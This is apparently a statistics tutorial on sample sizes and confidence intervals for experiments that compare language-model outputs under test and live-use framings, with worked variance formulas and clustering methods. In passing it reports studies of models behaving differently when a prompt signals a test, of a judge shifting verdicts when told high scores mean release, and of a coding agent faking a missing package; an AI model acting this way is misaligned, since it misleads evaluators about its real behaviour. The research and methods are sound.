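# Confidence intervals and sample sizes for language-model experiments with traces, framing conditions and repeated runs

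## The experiment: traces, framings and repeated runs

Researchers often study a language model by giving it the same material repeatedly and counting how often something happens, such as a refusal or a report that another program broke a rule. Many of these experiments also vary the text around the material, so that it describes a test in half of the presentations and ordinary use in the other half. The result is a difference between two percentages, and researchers usually use a confidence interval to express how far chance could have moved that difference.

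The outputs come in groups. Five answers about one document tend to resemble one another more than answers about five different documents do. The textbook formula for a percentage doesn't account for this, so it gives an interval of the wrong width.

The contrast between test and ordinary use gets so much attention because developers judge models by their test results, which are a poor guide to behaviour with users if a model acts differently when the prompt describes a test. Reading the output for signs of suspicion isn't enough to detect this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of every model studied separated test prompts from real users' prompts, while more than 93.9% of the outputs scored zero for voicing awareness of a test. Researchers therefore compare outcome rates, which requires many outputs.

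### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate step picks one, usually by a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support program with four possible next tokens, with probabilities of 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for passing the case to a human, 14.2% for asking a question and 1.9% for denying the request. With these probabilities, two runs on the same input pick different tokens a little over half the time.

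A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the same toy case, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 86.9%, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to 45.3%. The drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw early on can change everything after it. This matters most for agents, models that act through tools such as a search engine or a command line, because a different token can lead to a different action, which returns different information.

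Runs at temperature zero often differ, even though the program always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, points this out for commercial services. Hydari and Iqbal attribute it partly to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The effect is visible in final scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one coding agent ten times at temperature zero on the same 500 programming tasks, and it solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of them in each run.

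Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, removed the variation between runs by fixing the seed of every random-number generator on their own machine, so that repeated runs matched bit for bit. This helps with reproducing a result but is useless for measuring variation, because five such repeats are five copies of one run. From here on, a "run" means an independent sampling of the model on the same input.

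### Traces and framing conditions

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trace as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and treats "transcript" and "trajectory" as synonyms. If an agent had to move 200 rows from one database to another, the trace would contain each command the agent issued, what the database returned, and any reasoning the agent wrote along the way.

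A framing condition is a version of the surrounding text that changes how a fixed task or trace is presented. For example, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares a framing that describes the request as "part of an internal safety evaluation" with one that describes it as "sent by a user in a live interaction". The task and the rest of the sentence are the same in both.

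It is hard to keep everything except the framing the same across conditions. In one comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, the watched condition told the model that its reasoning would be reviewed and asked it to show its steps, while the unwatched condition asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. The watched outputs had over a thousand more characters of reasoning. The two prompts differ in the format they request as well as in the suggestion of being watched, and no amount of data from this pair can separate the effects of these two differences.

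Each framing is presented in a particular text, called its wording, and other wordings would have done as well. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, placed six texts announcing an evaluation and six describing live use around identical task text, and found that the choice among them could reverse a conclusion about larger and smaller models. Noël measured internal activity, not behaviour. For now, each framing has a single wording.

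Without repeated runs, researchers can't distinguish a framing effect on one item from ordinary variation in output. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that put the same decisions to three models in terms of gains and in terms of losses, three times each. In the conversational version, two outputs under different framings disagreed in 34.32% of comparisons, against a baseline of 7.12% for two outputs under the same framing.

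### Fixed traces and fresh traces

Two designs go by nearly the same description, and mixing them up leads to the wrong count of traces.

In a fixed-trace design, the traces exist before the experiment starts. The researcher shows each one to a model under every framing and records an answer, typically a verdict on what the agent did. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used this design with chatbot responses instead of agent traces. Three models judged each of 1,520 fixed responses under four framings, which differed in the information they gave the judge about the consequences of its verdicts. This produced 18,240 verdicts, one for each combination of response, judge and framing. One verdict per combination is enough to estimate an average shift over 1,520 responses, but not to tell whether a changed verdict on a particular response came from the framing or from random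 variation in the judge's output.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, used agent traces and repeated the runs. A judge model assessed each trace three times as it was and three times with an added sentence claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The majority verdict in each set of three counted as the result. Voting reduces the noise between runs but doesn't remove it. If a judge gets the verdict on a trace right 60% of the time, the majority of three runs is still wrong about 35% of the time, even without the added sentence.

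In a fresh-trace design, an agent attempts a task in each run and produces a new trace, which a test suite, a person or another model then scores. Bjarnason and colleagues used this design with 500 tasks and ten runs per task for each agent configuration. They found that two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies.

With fixed traces, the framing can change only how a model reads an existing record, whereas with fresh traces it can change what the agent does, and chance affects every step of the work. Thirty tasks with five runs each yield 150 fresh traces under one framing, but the number to enter in a formula meant for fixed traces is 30, because the five runs of each task share that task. For a fresh-trace experiment, "trace" in the later formulas should therefore be read as "task".

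Statisticians describe the factors in such a structure as crossed or nested. In a fixed-trace experiment with two framings, for example, each trace might have five runs under the test framing and five others under the live-use framing. Traces and framings are crossed because every trace appears under every framing. Runs are nested because each belongs to one trace under one framing. The third run under the test framing has no special connection with the third run under live use, because the run numbers are only labels.

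With fresh traces, tasks and framings are crossed, and traces are nested within each pairing of task and framing, one per run. If a model judges every trace several times, its verdicts form another nested layer. Tasks can also be grouped into higher layers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes typical test data as repeats within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains, with several models answering the same questions.

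Crossing traces with framings, so that every trace appears under both, is usually a good choice because each trace serves as its own comparison. If a researcher instead showed 15 traces under the test framing and 15 different ones under the live-use framing, the traces would be nested within framings. Then, if one batch happened to contain more misconduct, the resulting difference would look like a framing effect.

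### Effects, errors and intervals

Effects here are always in percentage points, meaning one percentage minus another. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, one judge marked 33.1% of a set of borderline-harmful responses as unsafe under the neutral framing, and 23.3% when its instructions linked high scores to release to millions of users. The effect is a fall of 9.8 percentage points, which is easy to confuse with the relative fall of about 30%.

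Now imagine repeating a whole experiment many times. The estimates would scatter, and the standard error is the typical size of that scatter (strictly, its standard deviation). Researchers normally run the experiment once, so they have to estimate the standard error from the data they have. For n independent yes/no outputs, each with chance p of a yes, the standard error of the observed rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

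The standard error of the proportion of heads is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses of a fair coin and 2.5 for 400, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The formula assumes that the n tosses are independent.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest version extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate. For example, 50 heads in 100 coin tosses would give an interval of roughly 40% to 60%. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* gives an interval of 31.45% to 37.09% for the 34.32% disagreement rate across framings. The 95% is the success rate of the method, and any single interval either contains the true value or does not.

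A difference between framings is statistically significant at the customary 5% level if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the framing had no effect. Testing this usually amounts to checking whether the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. A non-significant result does not show that the framing has no effect. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave a coding agent setup jobs that it could not honestly complete and counted how often it faked a missing software package. With a rule against faking in the prompt, the agent did so in 6 of 8 runs under the original prompt and 3 of 8 under a shortened one. This gap of 37.5 percentage points was not significant.

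Power is the chance that an experiment yields a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Eight runs on each side give well under 80% power, even for a gap as wide as the one Matter observed.

### Thirty traces, two framings, five runs

All the calculations use one invented experiment. A model reads each of 30 fixed traces and answers yes or no to the question "Did the agent break its instructions?" Each trace is run five times under a live-use framing and five times under a test framing, which gives 30 × 2 × 5 = 300 outputs. The answer is yes in 45 of the 150 live-use outputs (30%) and 90 of the 150 test outputs (60%).

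The experiment has T = 30 traces and R = 5 runs per trace under each framing. The chance of a yes on trace t under framing f is p_tf, which five runs can estimate only roughly. The framing effect Δ is the chance of a yes under the test framing minus the chance under live use, averaged over traces. The estimate here is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points.

Three of the 30 traces might look like this, with Y for yes and N for no:

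| Trace | Framing | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live use | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | Test | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | Live use | N | N | N | N | N | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | Test | N | N | N | N | N | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | Live use | N | Y | N | N | N | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | Test | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | 4 of 5 |

Perhaps the agent in trace 1 deleted a file it had been told to keep, and the agent in trace 2 did nothing questionable. Trace 3 is a borderline case, and the only one of the three where the framing seems to matter. A trace with a 90% chance of a yes would still get five yeses in five runs 59% of the time, so that result does not prove that the chance is 100%.

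Real experiments produce this mixture too. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that one agent they tested would succeed in all five attempts on 15.5% of the tasks and in at least one of five on 52.9%. That leaves about 47% of tasks where all five attempts fail and 37% where the result depends on the run. In Matter's experiment, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs made before the rule went into the prompt.

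Two outputs are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The five runs in each row are separate draws, so they would be independent to someone who already knew p_tf. But nobody knows p_tf beforehand, so after one yes on trace 1, another yes on trace 1 is likely, while the answer on trace 2 is as uncertain as before. If all 30 traces had the same chance of a yes under a given framing, the outputs would all be independent and it would be right to count 300. If every trace were like the first two, running it fifty times would give no more information than running it once. The invented data lie between these two cases, which leaves the question of how many independent observations the 300 outputs contain.

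## What the interval refers to, and how the sources of variation add up

The number of independent observations in the 300 outputs depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If the researcher cares only about these 30 traces, chance variation comes only from differences in the model's output between runs. A researcher who wants to know how the model treats agent traces in general also has to account for chance in which 30 traces were selected. The estimated effect is 30 percentage points in both cases, but the appropriate confidence intervals differ.

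The estimand is the exact quantity a researcher is trying to estimate, including the population it refers to. The framing effect Δ is an average of p_t1 − p_t0 over traces, where 1 is the test framing and 0 is live use. The fixed-trace estimand averages over the 30 traces in the experiment, and the population estimand averages over all the traces that those 30 represent.

### These traces, or traces like them

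The same distinction appears in guidance on benchmark scores from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

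The usual recipe for a standard error takes the standard deviation of the question results and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy and an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself while the same data leave open which is better on questions of that kind. (The publication also fits mixed-effects models, which narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy at the price of more assumptions.)

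Researchers disagree about how often the narrower question is the right one. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers it right for reporting on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed collection, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks it is rarely right, with exceptions such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem that someone wants solved for its own sake.

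Wang's position usually fits framing experiments better, because a claim such as "The model reports more violations when the prompt mentions a test" is about traces the model has not yet been shown. But Ye's case does arise, for example when the 30 traces are all the incidents a company logged last month and the company wants to know how far its monitor's verdicts on them depended on the prompt. There is then no wider population to generalize to.

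The population reading treats the traces as a random sample, but researchers rarely draw traces at random. They use the traces they have, or write new ones to cover the interesting cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used the most recent free problems on a programming site. They call the population reading of their results an idealisation, because they took every such problem from one window of time instead of drawing a random sample. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe independent sampling of tasks as an assumption that the way people build benchmarks doesn't guarantee, and add that more attempts at each task cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attaches a similar condition to its intervals, which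 apply beyond the tested questions only if those questions are representative.

The objection is correct, but it is a poor reason to report only the fixed-trace interval. If the traces are unrepresentative, the estimate has a bias that none of these intervals include, so even the population interval is probably too narrow. The fixed-trace interval is narrower still and does not correct the bias. It is more useful to name a population narrow enough to be believable, such as "traces of this coding agent on tasks like those in this suite".

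In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) list the kinds of task, model and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) that their conclusions about agent leaderboards extend to. They warn that tasks similar to those in a benchmark may still not represent real use.

An interval can also account for one source of variation but not another. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models answer questions around African-language content, reports that an assertive framing had an effect of 30.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 28.4 to 32.3. This interval accounts for the choice of the 100 source questions but not the choice of wordings, so the paper limits the result to the prompts it tested.

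### The variance of one rate

This calculation covers only the live-use framing, where the observed rate is 30%. Suppose the researcher draws T traces independently from a population and runs the model R times on each. Each trace has its own chance of a yes, p_t. We can build up the variance of the overall rate in four steps.

1. On one trace, a single yes/no output has variance p_t(1 − p_t). The average of R independent runs has variance p_t(1 − p_t)/R.
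2. Averaged over traces, this becomes w/R, where w is the run variance, the average of p_t(1 − p_t).
3. The chances p_t themselves differ from trace to trace, with between-trace variance b². By the law of total variance, which adds the variance within groups to the variance between them, the observed rate on a randomly drawn trace has variance b² + w/R.
4. Averaging over T independent traces divides this by T.

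The variance of one rate is therefore

(b² + w/R) / T.

More runs shrink only the second term, while more traces shrink both.

In the invented experiment, the live-use framing has w₀ = 0.12 and b₀² = 0.09. These must add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because a yes/no outcome with overall chance p always has total variance p(1 − p). A 30% rate determines this sum, but not how much each component contributes. NIST gives a real example in which models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

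With T = 30 and R = 5, the variance is (0.09 + 0.024)/30 = 0.0038, so the standard error is 6.2 percentage points. The formula for n = 150 independent outputs gives only 3.7 points.

The ratio between the two variances has a simple form. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between traces:

ρ = b² / (b² + w).

Dividing the correct variance by (b² + w)/(TR), the variance that TR independent outputs would have, leaves the design effect:

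1 + (R − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits this formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where interviewers visited several households in one district to save on travel and got similar answers. For live use, ρ is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43, and the design effect is 2.7, so the 150 outputs give as much information about the population rate as 55 independent ones. Under the test framing, with w₁ = 0.12 and b₁² = 0.12, ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 150 outputs are equivalent to 50 independent ones. If the answer never varied within a trace, ρ would be 1 and the outputs would be equivalent to 30 independent ones, one for each trace.

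For the fixed-trace estimand, the b² term drops out because a repeat of the experiment would use the same traces with the same p_t, so differences between traces add no variance. The variance is then w/(TR), which gives a standard error of 2.8 points for live use. The formula for independent outputs gives 3.7 points, which is now too large rather than too small. Ye gives the extreme case, in which a model always succeeds on half the problems and always fails on the other half. Every repeat gives exactly 50%, so the score has no sampling noise, yet the formula for independent outputs gives its largest possible standard error.

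Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted the same 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions. It solved 103 of the 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. It failed 83 tasks on all eight attempts and solved 10 on all eight, so only 35 had mixed results. Estimated from the variation within tasks, the standard deviation of a session's score is 1.01 percentage points, while the formula for independent outputs gives 1.75.

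Run variance can also be larger. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between single runs on the same 500 tasks, even at temperature zero. If the variance between runs is w/(TR), with T = 500 and R = 1, then w is at least 0.11, so the 0.12 in the invented experiment is realistic.

### The variance of the framing effect

Each trace appears under both framings, so the researcher can take the difference within each trace first and then average the 30 differences. The derivation follows the same steps as before. On trace t, the runs contribute p_t0(1 − p_t0)/R from live use and p_t1(1 − p_t1)/R from the test framing. These add because the two sets of runs are separate draws, and over traces they average to (w₀ + w₁)/R. The true change p_t1 − p_t0 also differs from trace to trace, and its variance is the effect variance τ². The estimated framing effect therefore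 has variance

(τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R) / T.

The between-trace variances b₀² and b₁² don't appear by name, but they are related to τ²:

τ² = b₀² + b₁² − 2c,

where c is the covariance between the two framings' rates across traces, a measure of how far a trace with a high rate under one framing also has a high rate under the other. Trace 1 in the earlier table, for example, got a yes every time under both. Subtracting one rate from the other removes whatever the trace contributes to both. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about comparing models: difficulty that affects all of them equally cancels when they face the same tasks, while an advantage that one model has on particular tasks does not. The effect variance τ² is what remains after the cancellation.

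The invented experiment has τ² = 0.09, so the framing effect has a standard deviation of 30 points across traces, and is near zero on some and very large on others. The variance of the estimate is (0.09 + 0.24/5)/30 = 0.0046, which gives a standard error of 6.8 points. If the researcher had used 30 traces for the live-use framing and 30 different ones for the test framing, with five runs on each, none of the variation between traces would cancel, and the standard error would be 9.3 points for the same number of outputs.

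If the interval refers only to these 30 traces, the τ² term drops out, just as b² did for a single rate. The variance is (w₀ + w₁)/(TR) = 0.24/150, and the standard error is 4.0 points. Treating the outputs as two independent groups of 150, which ignores which trace each output came from, would give a standard error of √((0.21 + 0.24)/150), or 5.5 points.

| Calculation | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
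|---|---|---|---|
| Population of traces | (τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R)/T | 6.8 points | 17 to 43 points |
| These 30 traces only | (w₀ + w₁)/(TR) | 4.0 points | 22 to 38 points |
| All outputs pooled as independent | (b₀² + b₁² + w₀ + w₁)/(TR) | 5.5 points | 19 to 41 points |

So the 300 outputs estimate the effect in the population about as precisely as 196 independent outputs would, and the effect on these traces about as precisely as 560 would. The second number can exceed 300 because each independent output would come from a new trace, and variation among those traces would add noise to the comparison.

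Sometimes a researcher draws traces at random from a limited stock, say 30 from a log of 60 incidents, and wants to describe the whole log. Survey statisticians account for the share of the stock already in the experiment by multiplying the between-group variance, τ², by 1 − T/N, where T is the number of traces drawn and N is the size of the stock. In the example this halves τ² and gives a standard error of 5.6 points. Qiu used this correction to predict how much benchmark scores would scatter under different sampling plans, and leaving it out put the predictions off by 13% to 35%.

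### When pooling makes the interval too narrow

Warnings about clustered data usually say that ignoring the clusters makes intervals too narrow. For a single rate in a population that is always true, provided the traces differ and each has more than one run. For a paired framing effect it depends on the numbers. The pooled variance and the correct one both contain (w₀ + w₁)/(TR), so the comparison comes down to what is left over, which is (b₀² + b₁²)/(TR) in the pooled variance and τ²/T in the correct one. Pooling makes the interval too narrow only when

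τ² > (b₀² + b₁²)/R,

and too wide when τ² is smaller than that.

In the example, the threshold is 0.21/5 = 0.042. The effect variance of 0.09 is well above it, so the pooled interval is too narrow. If the framing had shifted all the traces by more similar amounts, with τ² = 0.01, the correct standard error would have been 4.4 points, and the pooled standard error of 5.5 points would have been too large.

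When the two between-trace variances are equal, pooling makes the interval too narrow if the correlation between a trace's two rates is below 1 − 1/R, which is 0.8 for five runs. With a single run per trace and framing, this threshold is zero, so pooling makes the interval too wide unless traces with high rates under one framing tend to have low rates under the other. As the number of runs grows, the threshold for τ² falls towards zero and pooling becomes increasingly misleading. With 20 runs instead of five, the pooled standard error in the example would be 2.7 points and the correct one 5.8. For the fixed-trace estimand, pooling never makes the interval too narrow.

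Checking the condition on real data requires estimates of the variances. For a trace with k yeses in R runs, an unbiased estimate of p_t(1 − p_t) is

(R/(R − 1)) × (k/R) × (1 − k/R).

Trace 3 in the earlier table had one yes in five runs under live use, so its estimated run-to-run variance is 1.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, while the estimates for traces 1 and 2 are zero. The average of these estimates over all traces is the estimate of w for that framing. To estimate τ², the researcher takes the variance of the 30 observed differences and subtracts the estimate of (w₀ + w₁)/R, which is the part expected from run noise.

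The correction R/(R − 1) matters when R is small. Wang tested the estimators by taking five of the 1,000 recorded answers to each question in a mathematics benchmark. Without a correction for the small number of answers, the relative error was still about 70% with 2,000 questions, because a bias on every question doesn't average out. One run per trace is not enough to estimate run variance and effect variance separately.

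### How much repetition can buy

If variation between runs is small compared with variation between traces, repeating runs soon stops helping. Two studies have measured the relative size of these two sources of variation on real benchmarks, and their results appear to disagree.

Zhou and colleagues had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 scored runs. Their variance formula for a model's score is the one derived above for a single rate. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95, excluding two models that ran with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

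Pooled intervals were therefore too narrow for performance on new problems, by a median factor of 2.05, and too wide for performance on these 99 problems, by a median factor of 1.96. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide but should have been 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set. In simulations modelled on three of the systems, a pooled 95% interval contained the population rate only 60% to 72% of the time, and the fixed-set rate almost every time.

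Zhou and colleagues also calculated that going from one run to infinitely many reduces the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1 + w/b². The median factor across models was 1.34. Because interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14% and the most variable model's by 23%.

Wang made more than a hundred thousand pairwise comparisons of models across many benchmarks and found that run noise was usually larger than question noise. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to runs. It was about a sixth of the standard error due to runs for successive versions of two models in training, tested on 500 programming tasks. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models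 had a standard error of about 6 points with one answer per question and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduced it to 4, and doing both reduced it to 1 or 2.

Distinguishing b² from τ² resolves most of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to the score of one model, which is subject to the full between-problem variance b². Wang compares two models on the same questions, so the difficulty they share cancels in the difference and only τ² remains.

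Zhou and colleagues estimate b² at 0.188 for GPT-4.1 and 0.203 for GPT-4.1-mini, and w at 0.055 and 0.041. Differences between problems therefore contribute about four times as much variance as run noise. A paired comparison, though, subtracts twice the covariance between the two models' success rates from the sum of their b² values, 0.391. If those success rates have a correlation above about 0.76 across problems, run noise, at 0.096, contributes more than the remainder.

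Temperature also affects which source of variation dominates. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which keeps answers relatively consistent. When Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise dominated at 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, even with pairing. The total noise stayed about the same. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, different models found different scenarios hard, and the intraclass correlation for scenarios had a median of only 0.08, so pairing two models there cancels little of the variation.

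Wang's result may not carry over to framing effects of 20 to 40 points. A framing experiment puts the same model in front of the same trace twice, which ought to make the shared part large. But Wang's plots leave out pairs of models whose scores are far apart, and when the average effect is large, the effect can differ a lot between traces. Suppose two framings both have Δ = 30 points. The first turns 30% of traces from a certain no into a certain yes and does nothing to the rest, so τ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Runs on the same trace never vary, and the standard error with 30 traces is 8.4 points however often the researcher repeats them. The second raises the chance of a yes on every trace by exactly 30 points, so τ² is zero and each additional run reduces the standard error. With the example's run variances, the standard error would be 4.0 points with five runs and 2.0 with twenty.

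The invented experiment lies in between. Its standard error would be 10.5 points with one run per trace and framing, is 6.8 with five, and would fall to 5.5 with unlimited runs. The pooled figure in the table also happens to be 5.5, so pooling the five runs here gives a standard error that 30 traces could reach only with unlimited runs.

### When traces share a source

So far each trace has counted as an independent draw. This assumption is wrong if, for example, ten of the traces come from the same simulated company, with the same files and the same rules for the agent to break.

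Milletarì and Kundu arrange agent evaluations in three levels to deal with this. A scenario is a setting with its own tools and starting state, such as a shop's customer service. An instance is one task within a scenario, and a sample is one attempt at it. They use the same law of total variance to carry uncertainty from samples to instances and then from instances to scenarios. In one example, they simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and drew the tasks' true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. The average was 48.25% whether they kept the tasks separate or pooled all 400 attempts, but the standard error was 7.3 points with the tasks separate and 2.5 points with the attempts pooled.

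A framing experiment with S scenarios, M traces in each and R runs per trace and framing has one more term than before:

σ_S²/S + τ²/(SM) + (w₀ + w₁)/(SMR).

Here σ_S² is the variance between scenarios in the average framing effect, and τ² now covers only the differences between traces within a scenario. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how AI search tools mention brands and products, gives a similar three-level sum for users' needs, prompts expressing each need and repeated answers. It adds that when the set of needs is entirely fixed, the differences between needs only describe that set, and that they become sampling error once the needs are treated as a sample from a named population.

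Suppose the 30 invented traces came from ten scenarios with three traces each, and a third of the effect variance (0.03) lay between scenarios. The standard error would then rise from 6.8 to 8.1 points, with no change in the number of traces or outputs.

The effect of clustering depends on what the traces share. Qiu measured an intraclass correlation of 0.74 among mathematics problems made from the same template with different names and numbers, but a median of only 0.034 among programming tasks from the same code repository. Over repeated draws of 100 mathematics problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in the second case as in the first, so nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the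 time.

The choice between a fixed set and a population also applies to scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training in five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. The gain was 3.9 points in retail, 14.5 in banking support and around 9 in each of the other three, with standard errors of roughly 1 point. The average gain was 9.0 points. If only those five scenarios matter, combining the published standard errors gives the average a standard error of about 0.5 points. If they represent business settings in general, the standard error is about 1.7 points, estimated from the spread between five independent units.

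## Intervals from trace averages, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

A researcher can get an interval for the framing effect without estimating each quantity in the variance formulas, such as τ², that is unknown before the experiment. If the traces are independent, the spread of results across traces shows how far chance could have moved the average. The three methods below use that spread in different ways. Unless stated otherwise, they all give intervals for the effect in the population of traces.

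### One difference per trace

The simplest method reduces the 300 outputs to 30 numbers.

1. For each trace, calculate the proportion of yeses under each framing.
2. Subtract the live-use proportion from the test proportion. Trace 3 in the earlier table had four yeses in five under the test framing and one in five under live use, so its difference d_t is 60 points. For traces 1 and 2 it is zero.
3. Average the T differences to get the estimate of Δ.
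4. Calculate s, the standard deviation of the differences, with T − 1 as the divisor.
5. Divide s by √T to get the standard error.
6. Multiply the standard error by the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, and go that far on either side of the estimate.

The expected value of s² is τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R, which is 0.138 in the invented experiment, so s is about 37 points and the standard error is 6.8 points. The t multiplier for 30 traces is 2.045, which gives a 95% interval of 30 ± 14, or 16 to 44 points. The earlier table had 17 to 43 because it used 1.96, which is right only when the standard deviation is known. Here the standard deviation is estimated from 30 traces, and the larger multiplier allows for the uncertainty in that estimate.

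Steps 4 to 6 don't use the number of runs, because s already includes the extra scatter that run noise adds to the observed differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise recommends that when a model answers each benchmark question several times, you average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error across questions.

Miller also suggests eliminating run noise when the answer is a single token by using the probability that the model assigns to "yes" in place of the proportion from five runs. In the example, this would lower the standard error from 6.8 to 5.5 points, the same as unlimited runs would. The method doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning sampled in that run.

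### Clustered standard errors

Averaging by trace gets awkward when the analysis has to include other variables, such as trace length. Researchers then usually fit a regression to the individual outputs and correct its standard errors for clustering.

The correction goes back to *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986), which covers studies that measure the same people repeatedly. The paper gives variance estimates that are consistent, meaning that they approach the true value as the number of people grows. The estimates need only mild assumptions about how one person's measurements depend on each other, so the analyst doesn't have to describe that dependence correctly.

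Miller gives the version for an average score. Write s_ic for the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ for the average of all n scores, and SE for the ordinary standard error that treats the n scores as independent. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

The triple sum multiplies the deviations from the average for every pair of distinct scores within a cluster, then adds the products. If scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

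For a paired comparison, Miller applies the same idea to differences. In the framing experiment the steps are:

1. Within each trace, match each test run with a live-use run in any order and subtract, which gives 150 differences.
2. Subtract the overall average difference from each of them.
3. Add up the results within each trace, which gives 30 totals.
4. Square the totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by 150.

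The matching can be arbitrary because only the trace totals affect the result. Regressing the outcome on a 0/1 framing variable, with standard errors clustered by trace, gives the same answer.

With the same number of runs everywhere, each total is R times (d_t − Δ̂), where Δ̂ is the estimated effect, and the formula simplifies to √(Σ(d_t − Δ̂)²)/T. The first method divides the same square root by √(T(T − 1)) instead of T, so with 30 traces the clustered standard error is 6.7 points, 1.7% smaller than the first method's. Many programs multiply the variance by about T/(T − 1), which removes this difference. The intervals can then differ only in the multiplier, because some programs use 1.96 where t with T − 1 degrees of freedom would be better.

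The methods give different estimates when traces have different numbers of runs. Suppose one trace has 20 runs per framing and no effect, and another has 5 runs per framing and an effect of 60 points. The average of the two effects is 30 points, but a regression on all the outputs gives 12, because it weights each output equally. Δ is an average over traces, so the regression needs weights that give each trace the same influence.

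Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with about sixteen questions per passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. It was only 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test, which has about three questions per passage. Because clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, the score was about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

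These ratios apply to the score of one model. For a framing effect, the correction can also narrow the interval if the effect variance τ² is small enough.

### Resampling whole traces

The bootstrap imitates repeating the experiment. A program draws new data sets from the existing one, with replacement, and records how much the estimate changes between them. Since the traces are what the researcher sampled, the program should draw traces. This is the cluster bootstrap:

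1. Draw 30 traces at random with replacement. A typical draw misses about 11 of them and includes others two or more times.
2. For each trace drawn, copy all ten of its outputs, five from each framing, and give the copy a new identifier.
3. Calculate the framing effect in the new data set.
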